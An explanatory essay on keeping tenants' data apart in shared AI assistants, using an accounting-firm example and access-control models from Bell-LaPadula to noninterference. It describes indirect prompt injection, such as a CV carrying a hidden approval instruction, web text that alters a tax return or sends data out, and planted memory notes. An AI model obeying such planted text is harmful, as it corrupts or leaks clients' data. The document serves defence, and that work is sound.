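# Default-deny isolation between AI deployments, and how prompt injection and shared memory break it

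## What is being isolated, and why deny every flow by default?

Default-deny isolation is a security rule for computer systems that serve several parties at once. It forbids information from moving between the parties' data unless an explicit list allows it. Operating systems and databases have used versions of this rule for decades. It matters for AI because many companies now run one AI system for all their customers, or let one system use sets of data that a law or contract requires them to keep apart. A company could give each customer a separate copy of everything, but the cost would then rise with the number of customers, even if each one used the system very little, as Arceo and Narsing point out in *Securing the Agent* (2026).

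Suppose an accounting firm runs one assistant, built on a large language model, for two clients, A and B. The assistant reads each client's ledgers and letters and drafts tax returns and replies. It also uses a library of standard letters and forms (T), the firm's billing system (F) and the public web (W), where it looks up rates and deadlines. A and B are *tenants*, customers who share a service but whose data must be kept apart. A's records, B's records, T, F and W are five *domains*, bodies of data that are each under one access rule. Some data has to move between domains, since A's letters need standard wording and the billing system needs the hours worked for A, but none of A's data should ever reach B.

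Saltzer and Schroeder raised this worry in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, using the example of someone who gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop him from passing them on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They called this kind of restriction "putting strings on information" and reported that computer systems able to enforce it were rare and incomplete.

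### The parts of the system

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools it can call, such as search, email or a database. The model takes in text and produces more text, and the ordinary software around it, called the runtime, decides what text it gets. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies four open-source agents and identifies the cycle they share.

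At the accounting firm, the cycle would start when an employee asks the assistant to answer a letter the tax office sent to client A. The runtime fetches the session history and any stored notes that look relevant, one of which might say that A likes formal letters. It combines these with the firm's standing instructions and a description of the available tools to form the *system prompt*. The system prompt and the employee's request go into the *context window*, the text the model reads at once when producing its next output. The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool, such as a search through A's files. If it requests a tool, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

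So everything the assistant fetches ends up in one shared context. All four agents mix trusted and untrusted data this way, and Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt in any of them to keep one tool's output separate from the next tool's work. They contrast this with an operating system, where programs chained together in a script cannot read each other's memory and exchange results only through explicit channels.

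Information can pass between the firm's clients at each part of the system:

| Part | What it does | How A's information could reach B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text | Training on A's files leaves traces that the model reproduces for B |
| System prompt | Carries the standing instructions | Someone writes a detail about A into instructions that also serve B |
| Context window | Holds all the text for the current task | One session works for A and then for B, with A's text still in it |
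| Retrieval | Searches documents and adds the best matches | The search ranks A's document highest for B's question |
| Tools | Open files, send email, query databases | A tool runs on the firm's credentials, which open both clients' folders |
| Memory | Carries notes from one session to another | A note from A's session turns up in B's |

Retrieval is the part where a leak needs the least help. A search engine ranks documents by how well they match the question, and a good match has nothing to do with permission. If A and B are both dental practices, A's schedule of equipment depreciation may well be the best match for a question about B's. Arceo and Narsing write the missing condition down. For a user *u* and a query *q*, a safe search over a collection *D* returns only

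{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

where θ is the threshold for a good match and *P* is the access policy. Ordinary retrieval applies the first half and leaves out the second.

To measure the difference, they invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal), gave each 100 documents, and sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked about another's material. Without the policy check, 98 to 100% of the queries returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. With the check, none did. This is a small synthetic test, and its design nearly guarantees the zero, because a working filter will block other tenants' documents if every document is labelled with the right owner. The unfiltered result is more informative because the queries were ordinary questions with no trick in them.

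Tools raise a different problem. Arceo and Narsing note that agents often call tools with the agent's own credentials, regardless of what the user is allowed to see. The firm's assistant can open both clients' folders because it needs each of them at different times, but its credentials don't limit it to A's folder while it works for A.

*Shared memory is* stored text or records that an AI system writes in one session and reads in another, possibly for another user. Pirch and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses a long session into notes, it can store useful information alongside mistakes or planted text that then influence what it does later. They recommend giving each user of a multi-user agent a separate session store and working area.

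### The wrong reader and the wrong source

The table covers failures of *confidentiality*, in which data reaches someone who should not read it. *Integrity* is protection against influence from the wrong source, and it can fail without any data leaking. For example, text on a public web page could make the assistant change a figure in A's tax return. The return would then be wrong even though nobody outside had learned anything about A. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction between unauthorized release and unauthorized modification of information, and noted that an intruder can modify data without seeing it. They added that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. In the firm's case, that could be client B, who is supposed to send in documents for the assistant to process.

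A boundary therefore has to control flows in both directions. The assistant can read the template library, T, while working for A without compromising confidentiality, because T contains no secrets. But if it can also write to T, A's details could end up in a standard letter that B later receives, and A's wording could start to shape B's correspondence.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives inside data the model was asked to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence in the CV instructing the model to approve it. Current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt because of how they process text. Injection starts as an integrity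 failure and often leads to a confidentiality failure, because the planted instruction can be to fetch information and send it out.

### Refusal as the starting point

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and default-deny isolation rests mainly on three of them.

The first is *fail-safe defaults*: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. The system denies access unless its rules allow it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in.

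*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. If the firm's document search checks permissions but its spreadsheet tool opens the same files without checking, a file that the search refuses to show can still be read through the spreadsheet tool. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, since the permission may have changed since then.

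*Least privilege* means giving every program and every user only the access their current job needs. This is usually far less than the user's *entitlement*, which is everything her credentials allow. A partner in the firm may be entitled to see every client's books, but the assistant drafting one letter for her needs only client A's file and the template library.

Five domains give 5 × 4 = 20 directions in which information can move, and the firm needs only a handful of them. When it takes on a third client, C, there are six domains and 30 directions, ten of them new. Under default-deny, all ten begin closed, and somebody opens the few that C's work requires. Under default-allow, all ten begin open, and somebody has to think of each one that should be closed, including those between B and C, which the person setting up C's account may have no reason to consider.

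People will forget some of these rules whichever default they choose. Suppose the firm uses default-deny and forgets to permit the flow from T to C. The assistant's first letter for C lacks the standard clauses, an employee complains, and the firm adds the rule the same day. If the firm instead uses default-allow and forgets to forbid the flow from B to C, every task still succeeds, but a figure from B's accounts may appear in a summary for C, and the reader can't tell where it came from. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle on the grounds that a mistake in granting permission tends to end in a refusal, which users notice quickly, while a mistake in excluding people tends to end in access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

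The widely used database PostgreSQL contains both defaults. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a table starts with no rules about individual rows, so anyone with access to the table can reach every row in it. Once an administrator switches row security on, the default flips, and until someone writes a policy, ordinary users see no rows at all. (Superusers, and normally the table's owner, bypass the check, so the mediation is less than complete.)

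Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, shows the damage a missing policy can do. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that in January 2026 the security company found the site running on a hosted PostgreSQL database without row security policies. Anyone could therefore use the key that the site gave to every visitor's browser to read 1.5 million agent credentials, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. They could also edit any post on the site, and other agents read those posts as input, so the same omission broke both confidentiality and integrity. The first repairs stopped visitors from reading the sensitive tables, but public posts remained open to editing until Wiz reported that too. The site had kept working and become famous without the policies.

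When an exposure goes unnoticed, the damage is also hard to assess afterwards. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai, a company that resells access to many AI models, had left a storage area open to the public. It held more than 144,000 chat logs, some of them from a business customer's support chatbot. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* adds that the researchers found it in early August 2026 and saw it closed a month later. It is not known how long it had been open before they found it, or who else had copied the files. The reports do not establish whether someone forgot a restriction or removed one, so the case is better evidence that exposures can go unnoticed than that open defaults cause them.

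The argument that default-deny fails visibly holds only if a refusal produces an error that somebody sees, and some refusals don't. When a policy hides rows in PostgreSQL, the query returns fewer rows or none, without raising an error. The documentation warns that a backup made this way could be missing data without anyone knowing, and describes a setting that raises an error instead of filtering silently. This is a greater risk with an assistant than with a human clerk, because the assistant may write a fluent answer from whatever the search did return. Arceo and Narsing measured a related effect when their system searched the whole collection first and removed other tenants' passages afterwards. No data leaked, but with 50,000 passages in the collection, the right one almost never appeared in the top five results. They recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

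Refusals also annoy people. Pirch and colleagues expect permission systems for agents to have the same problem as those on mobile phones, where users tire of approving requests and grant more than they should. If every complaint leads to a broad exception, a default-deny list will gradually move back towards default-allow.

Default-allow has a particular problem with language models. One popular defence against prompt injection blocks text that contains known attack phrases and allows everything else. David C advises being wary of it, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Default-deny doesn't require a complete list of harmful sentences, which nobody could write, because a firm lists only the few flows it permits.

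### Three strengths of separation

Default-deny says which flows to refuse and leaves open how much the separated parties may share underneath. (How the firm should mark its domains, by rank or by owner, is another separate choice.)

The strongest arrangement gives each client its own model on its own machines. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested a version of this with three simulated tenants, and no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data. The tests included only attacks through prompts, so the result does not cover the systems around the models. But with 50 clients and three models, a firm would have to run 150 model services, while a shared design needs three. Even with separate models, the two copies of the assistant would both need the template library and the billing system, so some flows would still need rules.

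Most commercial services settle for separate sessions on shared machines. Each client's work has its own history, memory and working area, but all clients share the model servers and supporting services. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least common mechanism*, every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between its users. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) names the caches that model servers share between requests as one such path. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports another. ChatGPT ran each account's code in a separate container, but all the containers could reach one internal service for installing software, where one account's container could read what another's had written. The security firm Check Point used this to extract email data in a demonstration, and OpenAI has since closed the path.

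In the weakest arrangement, one session handles several domains, and the boundary has to hold around a single context window. The firm might choose this so that a partner can ask about any client in one conversation. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) examined agents whose database tool accepted a tenant's name as part of the request. The agents attempted 26 reads across tenants, and the tool served all of them.

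Later sections test the second and third arrangements, which companies mostly run and researchers mostly attack. The third is also harder to avoid than it looks, because even a session that works only for client A handles several domains as soon as it opens a web page. Strangers wrote that page, and its text is now in the same session as A's accounts.

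## Should customers be kept apart by levels or by categories?

When a web page and client A's accounts are in the same session, the software around the assistant needs a way to tell them apart. It usually relies on a *label*, a mark attached to data that shows who may read it or how far its source is trusted. A label can hold a *level*, a rank on an ordered scale such as public, internal and secret. It can also hold a *category*, an unranked name for a subject or an owner, such as client A. Many offices stamp their papers with levels such as "internal" or "confidential", but at the accounting firm such a stamp would not keep client A's ledgers away from client B.

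### No reading up, no writing down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) describes a secure computer system mathematically. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), one of many later restatements of the model, reduces it to two rules. In these rules, λ(*s*) is the level of a running program *s* and λ(*o*) is the level of a file *o*, on a scale such as unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret.

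- *s* may read *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*), so a program can't read up.
- *s* may write to *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*), so a program can't write down.

The rule on reading is obviously needed. To show why writing needs one too, Sandhu imagines that Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is trustworthy, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies Tom's file to a place where Harry can open it. A rule about who may read the original doesn't prevent this, because Harry reads only the copy, but the ban on writing down to a lower level does. If Tom's file is secret, the editor has to run at the secret level to open it, and it can then write only to files that are secret or higher. Harry has no clearance, so he can't read them.

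People are exempt from the ban. Someone with a secret clearance may write an unclassified document because she is trusted to leave the secrets out. She logs in at the lower level to do this, so that none of the programs she runs can access anything secret. An AI assistant should be treated like those programs, because a prompt injection can make it behave just like Harry's editor without any change to its code.

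The two rules protect only confidentiality. They allow an unclassified program to overwrite a secret file that it can't read, so some systems let a program write only at its own level. In 1977 K. J. Biba proposed a matching pair of rules for integrity. Sandhu gives the strict version as follows, where ω is how far the system trusts a program or a file.

- *s* may read *o* only if ω(*s*) ≤ ω(*o*).
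- *s* may write to *o* only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*).

Suppose the accounting firm gives its template library high integrity and the public web low integrity. A session has to run at high integrity to edit the standard letters and at low integrity to read web pages, so no session can do both. Text written by strangers then can't get into the templates.

The firm can't use a single scale for both secrecy and trust. If one label served for both, the two pairs of rules together would let a session read and write only at its own rank, so no information could move between ranks. Systems that provide both kinds of protection give everything two labels.

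### Two confidential files

A's ledgers and B's ledgers are both confidential. When the assistant answers a letter for A, its session runs at the confidential level. B's ledger and A's letter are at that level too, so the session may read the ledger and write B's figures into the letter without breaking either rule. Sandhu points out the same gap in the story of Tom, Dick and Harry, where the rules would have been useless if Harry had also held a secret clearance.

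Levels cannot fully isolate clients from each other. Any two levels are comparable, so data can flow in at least one direction between every pair of clients. If A ranks above B, for example, A's data cannot reach B, but B's data can still flow up to A. A firm with 50 clients has 2,450 possible one-way flows between them. Even if it gave each client its own level, half of those flows, 1,225, would be open, and the client at the top could receive everyone's data.

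### Adding the owner to the label

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) showed that labels don't have to form a single scale. One example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each file's label is the set of record types it contains, and information may move only to a file whose label includes all of those types. Medical data can go to a file marked {medical} or {medical, financial}, but not to one marked {financial}.

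She also showed that such sets combine with levels. A label is then a pair (*L*, *S*), where *L* is a level and *S* a set of categories, and

(*L*₁, *S*₁) dominates (*L*₂, *S*₂) if and only if *L*₁ ≥ *L*₂ and *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂.

One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its set of categories contains the other's. The rules on reading and writing stay the same, except that "dominates" replaces "is at least as high as". A session may read what its label dominates, and may write only to places whose labels dominate its own.

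The set {A} doesn't contain {B}, and {B} doesn't contain {A}. Neither label dominates the other, whatever happens to the levels unless one side's set grows, so the two are *incomparable* and nothing may flow either way. That is the relation the firm wanted and couldn't get from ranks. Here are its five domains as a session with the label (confidential, {A}) would meet them:

| Domain | Label | May the session read it? | May the session write to it? |
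|---|---|---|---|
| Public web (W) | (public, { }) | Yes | No |
| Template library (T) | (internal, { }) | Yes | No |
| A's records | (confidential, {A}) | Yes | Yes |
| B's records | (confidential, {B}) | No | No |
| Billing system (F) | (confidential, {A, B}) | No | Yes |

The session can use a standard letter but can't save A's details into one, and it can post hours to the billing system without seeing what B owes. The "No" for writing to the web also rules out searches, because a search query is a write and could contain A's name or turnover. Under the strict rule, a session that has opened A's file can't even look up a filing deadline on the web, so the firm must fetch public information in a separate session or make an exception.

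These labels permit nine of the 20 directions between the five domains. Text may flow from the web to the other four domains, from the templates to the two clients and to billing, and from each client to billing. When client C signs up, the firm creates a category for C and adds it to the billing system's label. This opens three of the ten new directions and leaves the other seven closed, including all four between C and the existing clients.

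Nine is still more than the firm needs. For instance, the labels would let web text flow into the template library, because that reveals no secret. Sandhu stresses that the label rules are "only if" conditions, so a program that passes them still needs ordinary permission. The explicit list of permitted flows can therefore be much shorter than the list the labels would allow.

### What a mixed document may do

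Now suppose a partner asks for a report comparing A's staff costs with B's. The report needs a label of its own. It gets the *join* of its sources' labels, which is the least restrictive label that still respects all of them. For pairs, the join takes the higher level and merges the sets:

(*L*₁, *S*₁) ⊕ (*L*₂, *S*₂) = (max(*L*₁, *L*₂), *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂).

The report is therefore labeled (confidential, {A, B}). A reader at client A holds (confidential, {A}), which doesn't dominate the report's label, and the same is true of a reader at client B, so only someone who works for both clients, such as a partner, may read the report.

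Denning derived the join from two requirements. First, each source must be able to flow into the result. Otherwise the system would allow someone to add two numbers but forbid copying one of them, even though adding zero to a number copies it. Second, any place that may receive A's data and B's data separately must also be able to receive the mixture, because a program could combine them there anyway. Mathematicians call a set of labels a lattice if every pair has such a join and there is a lowest label, here used for public data.

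Information also travels through decisions. Denning's example is a program that sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero. If *b* was nonzero beforehand, anyone who looks at it afterwards can tell whether *a* was zero, even when the program did nothing. At the accounting firm, an assistant might send B a reminder only if A has not filed yet. The reminder contains no text from A's records, but B could learn something from whether it arrives. The label rules prevent this if the firm applies them to whole sessions, because a session that can read A's file then can't write to anything B reads.

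The rules do not cover some signals. Denning left out a program's effect on a machine's load, which another program can observe. According to Sandhu, such channels can carry several million bits per second when nobody has worked to restrict them.

### Labels that only go up

With *n* clients there are 2ⁿ possible sets of categories, so 50 clients give about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer doesn't need to create every set in advance, because it can record a label for 50 clients as 50 yes-or-no marks. In practice people use few combinations. Sandhu reproduces a lattice that G. W. Smith based on common military practice. Its four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, but it uses only 21. Apart from the top label, none of these combines more than three categories.

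The join causes more trouble than the number of sets, because it never removes a category. Denning describes several systems in which a program's label is the join of everything it has read or opened, and never falls. If a partner keeps one assistant session open and asks it about ten clients in a day, the session carries ten categories by evening. Everything it writes from then on carries all ten, even a note unrelated to any client, and only someone with clearance for all ten clients may read it.

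The billing system has the same problem from the start. An invoice for A draws on the billing system, whose label is {A, B}, so a session that reads the system can produce only an invoice marked {A, B}, which A may not read. The firm can split the billing records by client, which removes the join, or allow a *declassification*, a deliberate exception that lets data reach more readers. Without either, documents gradually move towards the top of the lattice. Denning's rules let information from every class reach the top label but let none of it leave. Sandhu notes that in some of the most sensitive government systems nobody holds the top clearance.

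Even raising a file's label can leak information. If a session working for A raises the label on a file that B's staff could see, the file disappears from their view. Denning observed that a program could use this disappearance as a signal. Sandhu's remedy is to let a program raise a file's label only while it runs at the file's old label, so that it has no secrets from a higher level to send.

All of these problems arise sooner in systems that track labels inside an agent than they would for a filing clerk, because one context window may hold text from many sources.

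### When the past decides

The lattice allows a partner to have clearance for both A and B, but some professions forbid it. In the City of London in the 1980s, a market analyst who knew one oil company's plans could not advise its competitor, and the Stock Exchange's rules on this had the force of law. Brewer and Nash formalized this practice in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* in 1989.

"The Chinese Wall Security Policy" sorts companies into conflict-of-interest classes, each holding firms that compete with one another. A new analyst may open any company's file. If she opens Oil Company-A's file, she may still open Bank-A's, because banks don't compete with oil companies, but the system will refuse her Oil Company-B's. If she had opened Oil Company-B's file first, the system would refuse her Oil Company-A's instead. Her access depends on what she has already read, even though the labels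 on the files stay the same.

To apply this, the system keeps a table *N* in which *N*(*u*, *c*) is true if user *u* has ever had access to file *c*. Let *x* stand for a file's conflict class and *y* for its company. User *u* may open file *r* if and only if, for every file *c* that she has already opened,

*x*(*c*) ≠ *x*(*r*) or *y*(*c*) = *y*(*r*).

A person may open a file only if every file they opened earlier belongs to a different class or to the same company. Nobody can therefore open files from more than one company in a class, so a firm serving 40 competing dental practices needs at least 40 people to cover all their files.

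Brewer and Nash claimed that the levels and categories of Bell and LaPadula can't express this policy. With three classes of three companies each, a manager could work out the 27 permitted combinations and assign one to each analyst in advance. But the analysts could no longer choose which companies to work on. If one of them fell ill, the manager couldn't safely hand that analyst's client to a colleague, because the labels don't record which files the colleague has read.

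Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, disagreed, objecting first to Brewer and Nash's write rule, which forbids a user to write to one company's file while she can read another company's. Suppose John works for Bank A and an oil company, while Jane works for Bank B and the same oil company. Without this rule, a malicious program running on John's account could copy Bank A's secrets into the oil company's file, where Jane would read them. But Sandhu worked out that the rule would also stop an analyst with two clients from writing anything at all. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also found the rule very restrictive and proposed building additional walls as information moves.

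Sandhu's repair separates a user from his sessions. John may serve both the bank and the oil company, but each of his sessions handles only one of them and carries a fixed label. His personal clearance rises as he reads. Any label that names two competitors counts as the top label, which no user may hold, so his clearance can never rise that far. This scheme fits inside a lattice because the rising clearance stores the history that Brewer and Nash said the system must keep. They were right that labels that never change are not enough on their own, and Sandhu was right that the policy doesn't need a different theory.

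### An assistant that remembers

An accountant can't forget A's profit margins when she closes the file, so the wall has to follow her around. The assistant is in a different position. Its model reads only the context window, and if the firm discards everything at the end of a session for A, the next session can serve B as if a new employee had walked in. One assistant could then work for all 40 dental practices. (The wall still applies to the employee who sits in front of it and asks about A in the morning and B in the afternoon.)

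Memory removes that advantage. If notes from A's session turn up in B's, the two sessions count as one reader, and the firm is back to needing 40 assistants. Brewer and Nash warned against treating each program a person runs as a separate reader, since she could then open two competitors' files by using two programs. She would carry information between the programs, as the memory store does between the assistant's sessions. Training the model on A's files is worse, because the firm can't discard the traces when a session ends, and a strict reading of the wall would bar that model from ever working for B.

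The simplest remedy is to retain nothing. Denning reported that this was the usual answer in the 1970s for programs that served several customers, and she suggested that controlling information flows would let such programs keep what was not confidential. For the assistant, that means giving each note the label of the session that wrote it. A later session loads only the notes that its own label dominates. Each customer's notes then carry over only to that customer's later sessions.

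This also keeps useful notes from other clients, and users will notice. Suppose the assistant learns, while working for A, that the tax office rejects a certain form if one box is empty, and writes a note about it. The note would help every client. But the session carried {A}, so the note does too. B's sessions can't read it, and the assistant will make the same mistake when it works for B. To share the note, somebody has to check that it reveals nothing about A and then release it.

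Brewer and Nash provide for such releases by setting aside one body of *sanitised* data, which everyone can read and which is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. They assume that this can be done if there is enough data to hide the source. A small firm may not have enough. If A and B are its only dental clients, a published "average margin for dental clients" lets A work out B's margin by doubling the average and subtracting its own.

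### Half a million pairs

Categories without levels are in everyday use in SELinux, a part of Linux that checks labels on programs and files, through a feature called multi-category security. Coker, in *MCS*, explains that the designers wanted some of the benefits of military-style labels in an easier-to-use form, so they kept the categories and gave every program the same level, s0. Red Hat's *Using Multi-Category Security (MCS) for data confidentiality* documents the current version, which has 1,024 categories, c0 to c1023. A user needs all of a file's categories to open it. This check comes after the ordinary permission checks, so it can deny access but not grant it.

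Its best-known job is to separate virtual machines, the simulated computers that let a hosting company run many customers' systems on one physical machine. The hypervisor, the software that creates them, should keep them apart by itself. Fedora Project's *SVirt Mandatory Access Control* (2009) justifies a further barrier on the grounds that a bug in the hypervisor might otherwise let one virtual machine attack another, or the host machine.

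The labelling is automatic. Red Hat's *sVirt Labeling* shows a virtual machine running with the label s0:c87,c520 and a disk image that carries the same two categories. The system picks the categories at random for each machine. If it used one category per machine, it would run out after 1,024. With two, the number of possible labels is

1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776,

which Red Hat rounds to about 500,000.

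The pairs keep machines apart because access depends on dominance. Two different pairs can't contain one another, even when they share a number, so neither dominates the other. A machine with {c87, c520} therefore can't open the files of a machine with {c87, c600}. The pair is only a label that no other machine on the host has, and neither c87 nor c520 stands for a customer.

For some years, libvirt, the toolkit that assigns the labels, had a flaw in how it generated them, which Berrangé (2021) describes in *security: fix SELinux label generation logic*. It drew two random numbers for each machine, and if they matched, it gave the machine a single category. Say one machine got {c117} and another got {c117, c720}. The second machine could open the first one's files because its set contained the first one's category. If the draws were even, a single-category label would have come up about once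 in 1,024 times, and each other machine on the host would have had about a one in 512 chance of holding the same category. The danger was small, but it was hard to spot because each label looked valid by itself. The fix was to discard draws with two equal numbers.

According to Red Hat, a user of this system may both read and change any file whose categories are a subset of her own. Unlike the lattice, the system does not ban writing down, so someone who holds categories A and B can copy the contents of A's file into B's. The scheme protects virtual machines because each one holds only a single customer's label. If the accounting firm gave one assistant process the categories of all its clients, the operating system would not protect any of them from that process.

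Under the standard policy, category checks cover virtual machines, containers and a few other services, but not ordinary human users until an administrator adds a rule. Also by default, a change to a user's categories takes effect only when she next logs in, so someone who has just lost access to client A keeps it until she logs out. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of this kind of remembered permission.

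### Where ranks belong

Levels still suit cases where one side stands above the other. Inside client A, for example, the director may read everything the bookkeeper reads, plus the payroll. The firm can mark A's payroll (secret, {A}) and A's invoices (confidential, {A}), and a director with clearance for the payroll still can't see any of B's files. Red Hat gives a similar example of a research organisation with four levels and three projects, where a file may be secret for Project Y and irrelevant to Project X. Levels are also separate from administrative power. Red Hat's *Using Multi-Level Security (MLS)* notes that even someone logged in as the system administrator can't read top-secret files.

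Even within one customer, levels work only if the readers can be ranked so that each can read everything those below can read. If A's personnel office and sales team each keep files from the other, neither can be ranked above the other. This is the same problem that A and B have as separate customers, so A needs categories internally too.

The other natural use of levels is to rank sources by trust. The firm might rank its own templates above documents from clients, and those documents above the public web. When it adds a new source, someone only has to choose its rank, which determines the rules between that source and all the others. This ranking also closes the route from the web to the template library that the confidentiality labels left open.

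Biba's strict rules make this laborious. A session that prepares A's tax return at high integrity can't read the web page with this year's rates, or even the letter that A sent in last week. Somebody has to check the figure and make an *endorsement*, a deliberate exception that treats data from an untrusted source as trusted. The firm can instead let the session fall to low integrity, but then an employee has to check the whole return.

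A full label for the firm therefore has a level and a set of owners for confidentiality, and a separate rank for integrity. Sandhu shows that the combination is still a single lattice, so the same simple check can enforce all of it. He describes S. B. Lipner's design for ordinary commercial data processing, which has three integrity levels, two integrity categories, two confidentiality levels and three confidentiality categories. That allows 3 × 2² × 2 × 2³ = 192 labels, of which Lipner needed nine. To make the design workable, Lipner had to let one group of system programs write down, against the rules.

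One common kind of business rule doesn't fit into any lattice. Suppose the firm wants A's figures to reach an industry survey, but only through a program that removes names. The firm would allow data to flow from A to the program and from the program to the survey. In a lattice, allowing both flows also allows A's figures to go directly to the survey, which the firm wants to forbid. Sandhu notes that systems usually handle such cases as exceptions outside the lattice, so the firm has to list the permitted route as a separate flow.

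## How are the permitted flows listed, and what do they allow in combination?

A list of permitted flows is easiest to check when drawn as a directed graph, with a point for each domain and an arrow for each permitted flow. The accounting firm's five domains could have up to 20 arrows between them, but under default-deny the graph starts with none.

The firm adds four, each for an ordinary reason:

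| Arrow | Why the firm wants it |
|---|---|
| A → T | An employee improves a letter while working for A and saves it as a template |
| T → B | B's letters need the standard wording |
| W → T | Templates quote rates and deadlines from the tax office's website |
| A → F | The billing system needs the hours worked for A |

### Following the arrows

A paragraph that mentions A's turnover can now pass through the template library into B's letter, although both clients' sessions use only listed flows. Text from the web can also reach B. If a stranger's page contains planted instructions and somebody copies its text into a template, every session that uses the template for B will read those instructions. The four entries therefore permit six flows, and the two unlisted ones are a leak (A → B) and a path for prompt injection (W → B).

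Mathematicians call the larger set the *transitive closure* of the list. It is the smallest set of arrows that contains the list and also contains *x* → *z* whenever it contains *x* → *y* and *y* → *z*. A computer can find it by starting at each domain and following arrows until it reaches nothing new. For 50 domains, a standard method takes 50³ = 125,000 small steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

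A shared library weakens isolation most when every client's session can write to it. If 50 clients' sessions may all read and write T, the list has 100 arrows, and its closure permits all 2,450 flows from one client to another. If the firm deletes the 50 arrows into T, that number falls to zero. If it misses one client's arrow, that client's data can still reach the other 49.

The closure describes what could travel, which may be more than what does. For example, A's sessions might only ever save harmless wording. The closure can also miss flows, because it starts from the arrows on the list, and the underlying machines may allow flows that are missing from the list.

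The simplest fix is to delete A → T. But then every improvement to a letter stays with the client it was written for, and employees will probably start pasting text across by hand. If the firm wants to keep sharing improvements, it needs something between A and the library that removes A's details and lets the wording through.

### What B must not notice

To say what "held back" means, Goguen and Meseguer introduced *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. The test works by deletion. Let α be the sequence of everything that happens in the system, and let purge(α, B) be the same sequence without the actions of any domain that may not affect B. The system is secure for B if, for every possible α,

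view_B(α) = view_B(purge(α, B)).

At the firm, this means replaying the day with A's work removed. If B's session gets a different answer, or even a different error message, A has interfered. The definition doesn't mention files or labels, so it also covers a leak that doesn't pass through a file, such as the reminder that B receives only when A has not yet filed.

The standard is strict enough to rule out leaks that most firms would accept. For example, if A's and B's invoices share one counter, B sees its invoice numbers jump from 1041 to 1043 and learns that someone else received 1042.

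The definition also doesn't fit the firm's list, which lets A affect T and T affect B but doesn't let A affect B. The purge for B deletes A's work on the templates, which changes B's letter, so the system fails the definition even if the new wording contains nothing about A. Ordinary noninterference suits only lists whose closure adds no arrows. John Rushby showed in 1992 that these lists are exactly the policies of multilevel security, which a lattice of labels can express.

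### A named intermediary

Suppose the firm now puts a reviewer, R, in sole charge of the library. Sessions for A may send drafts to R, and sessions for B may read what R publishes. The list contains A → R and R → B, and the firm wants A to reach B only through R. This policy is *intransitive* because allowing A → R and R → B does not allow A → B directly.

Haigh and Young adapted the deletion test to such policies in 1987. Rushby adopted their definition in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, though he argued that their theorem for checking it was wrong and proved another. An action by A now survives the purge for B if a chain of permitted arrows could have carried its effect to B afterwards, with each domain on the way acting in order. Take four events:

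1. A's session sends R a draft.
2. R publishes a letter.
3. A's session sends R a second draft.
4. B's session opens the library.

The purge for B deletes only the third event, because R has done nothing since. B must therefore see exactly what it would have seen if A had never sent the second draft. If any of that draft reaches B, some flow bypasses R.

Rushby's example is an encryption device that connects a confidential network to a public one. Message contents may leave only through the encryption unit. Addresses have to stay readable, so they go through a separate bypass. Intransitive noninterference guarantees that nothing leaves by a third route, but not that the encryption is strong or that the bypass sends only addresses.

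The same goes for R. Once R publishes something, the test retains everything A did beforehand, so R could publish A's whole ledger and still pass the test. R itself must therefore release only what a stated rule allows and keep traces of one draft out of later letters, and the text under review must not be able to change the rule. This is easiest to establish when R has few possible outputs. A program that passes on one of 16 form codes reveals at most four bits each time, whatever is in A's records, and an engineer can confirm that by reading its code.

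A language model in the same position would read the rule and the draft in one context window, and the draft could contain instructions. It would also write free prose, where the choice of examples or phrasing can carry a hidden detail about A. Engineers can't confirm from a model's weights that it will always follow the rule. Good test results are weaker evidence than they would be for ordinary software, because an attacker can look for inputs the tests missed.

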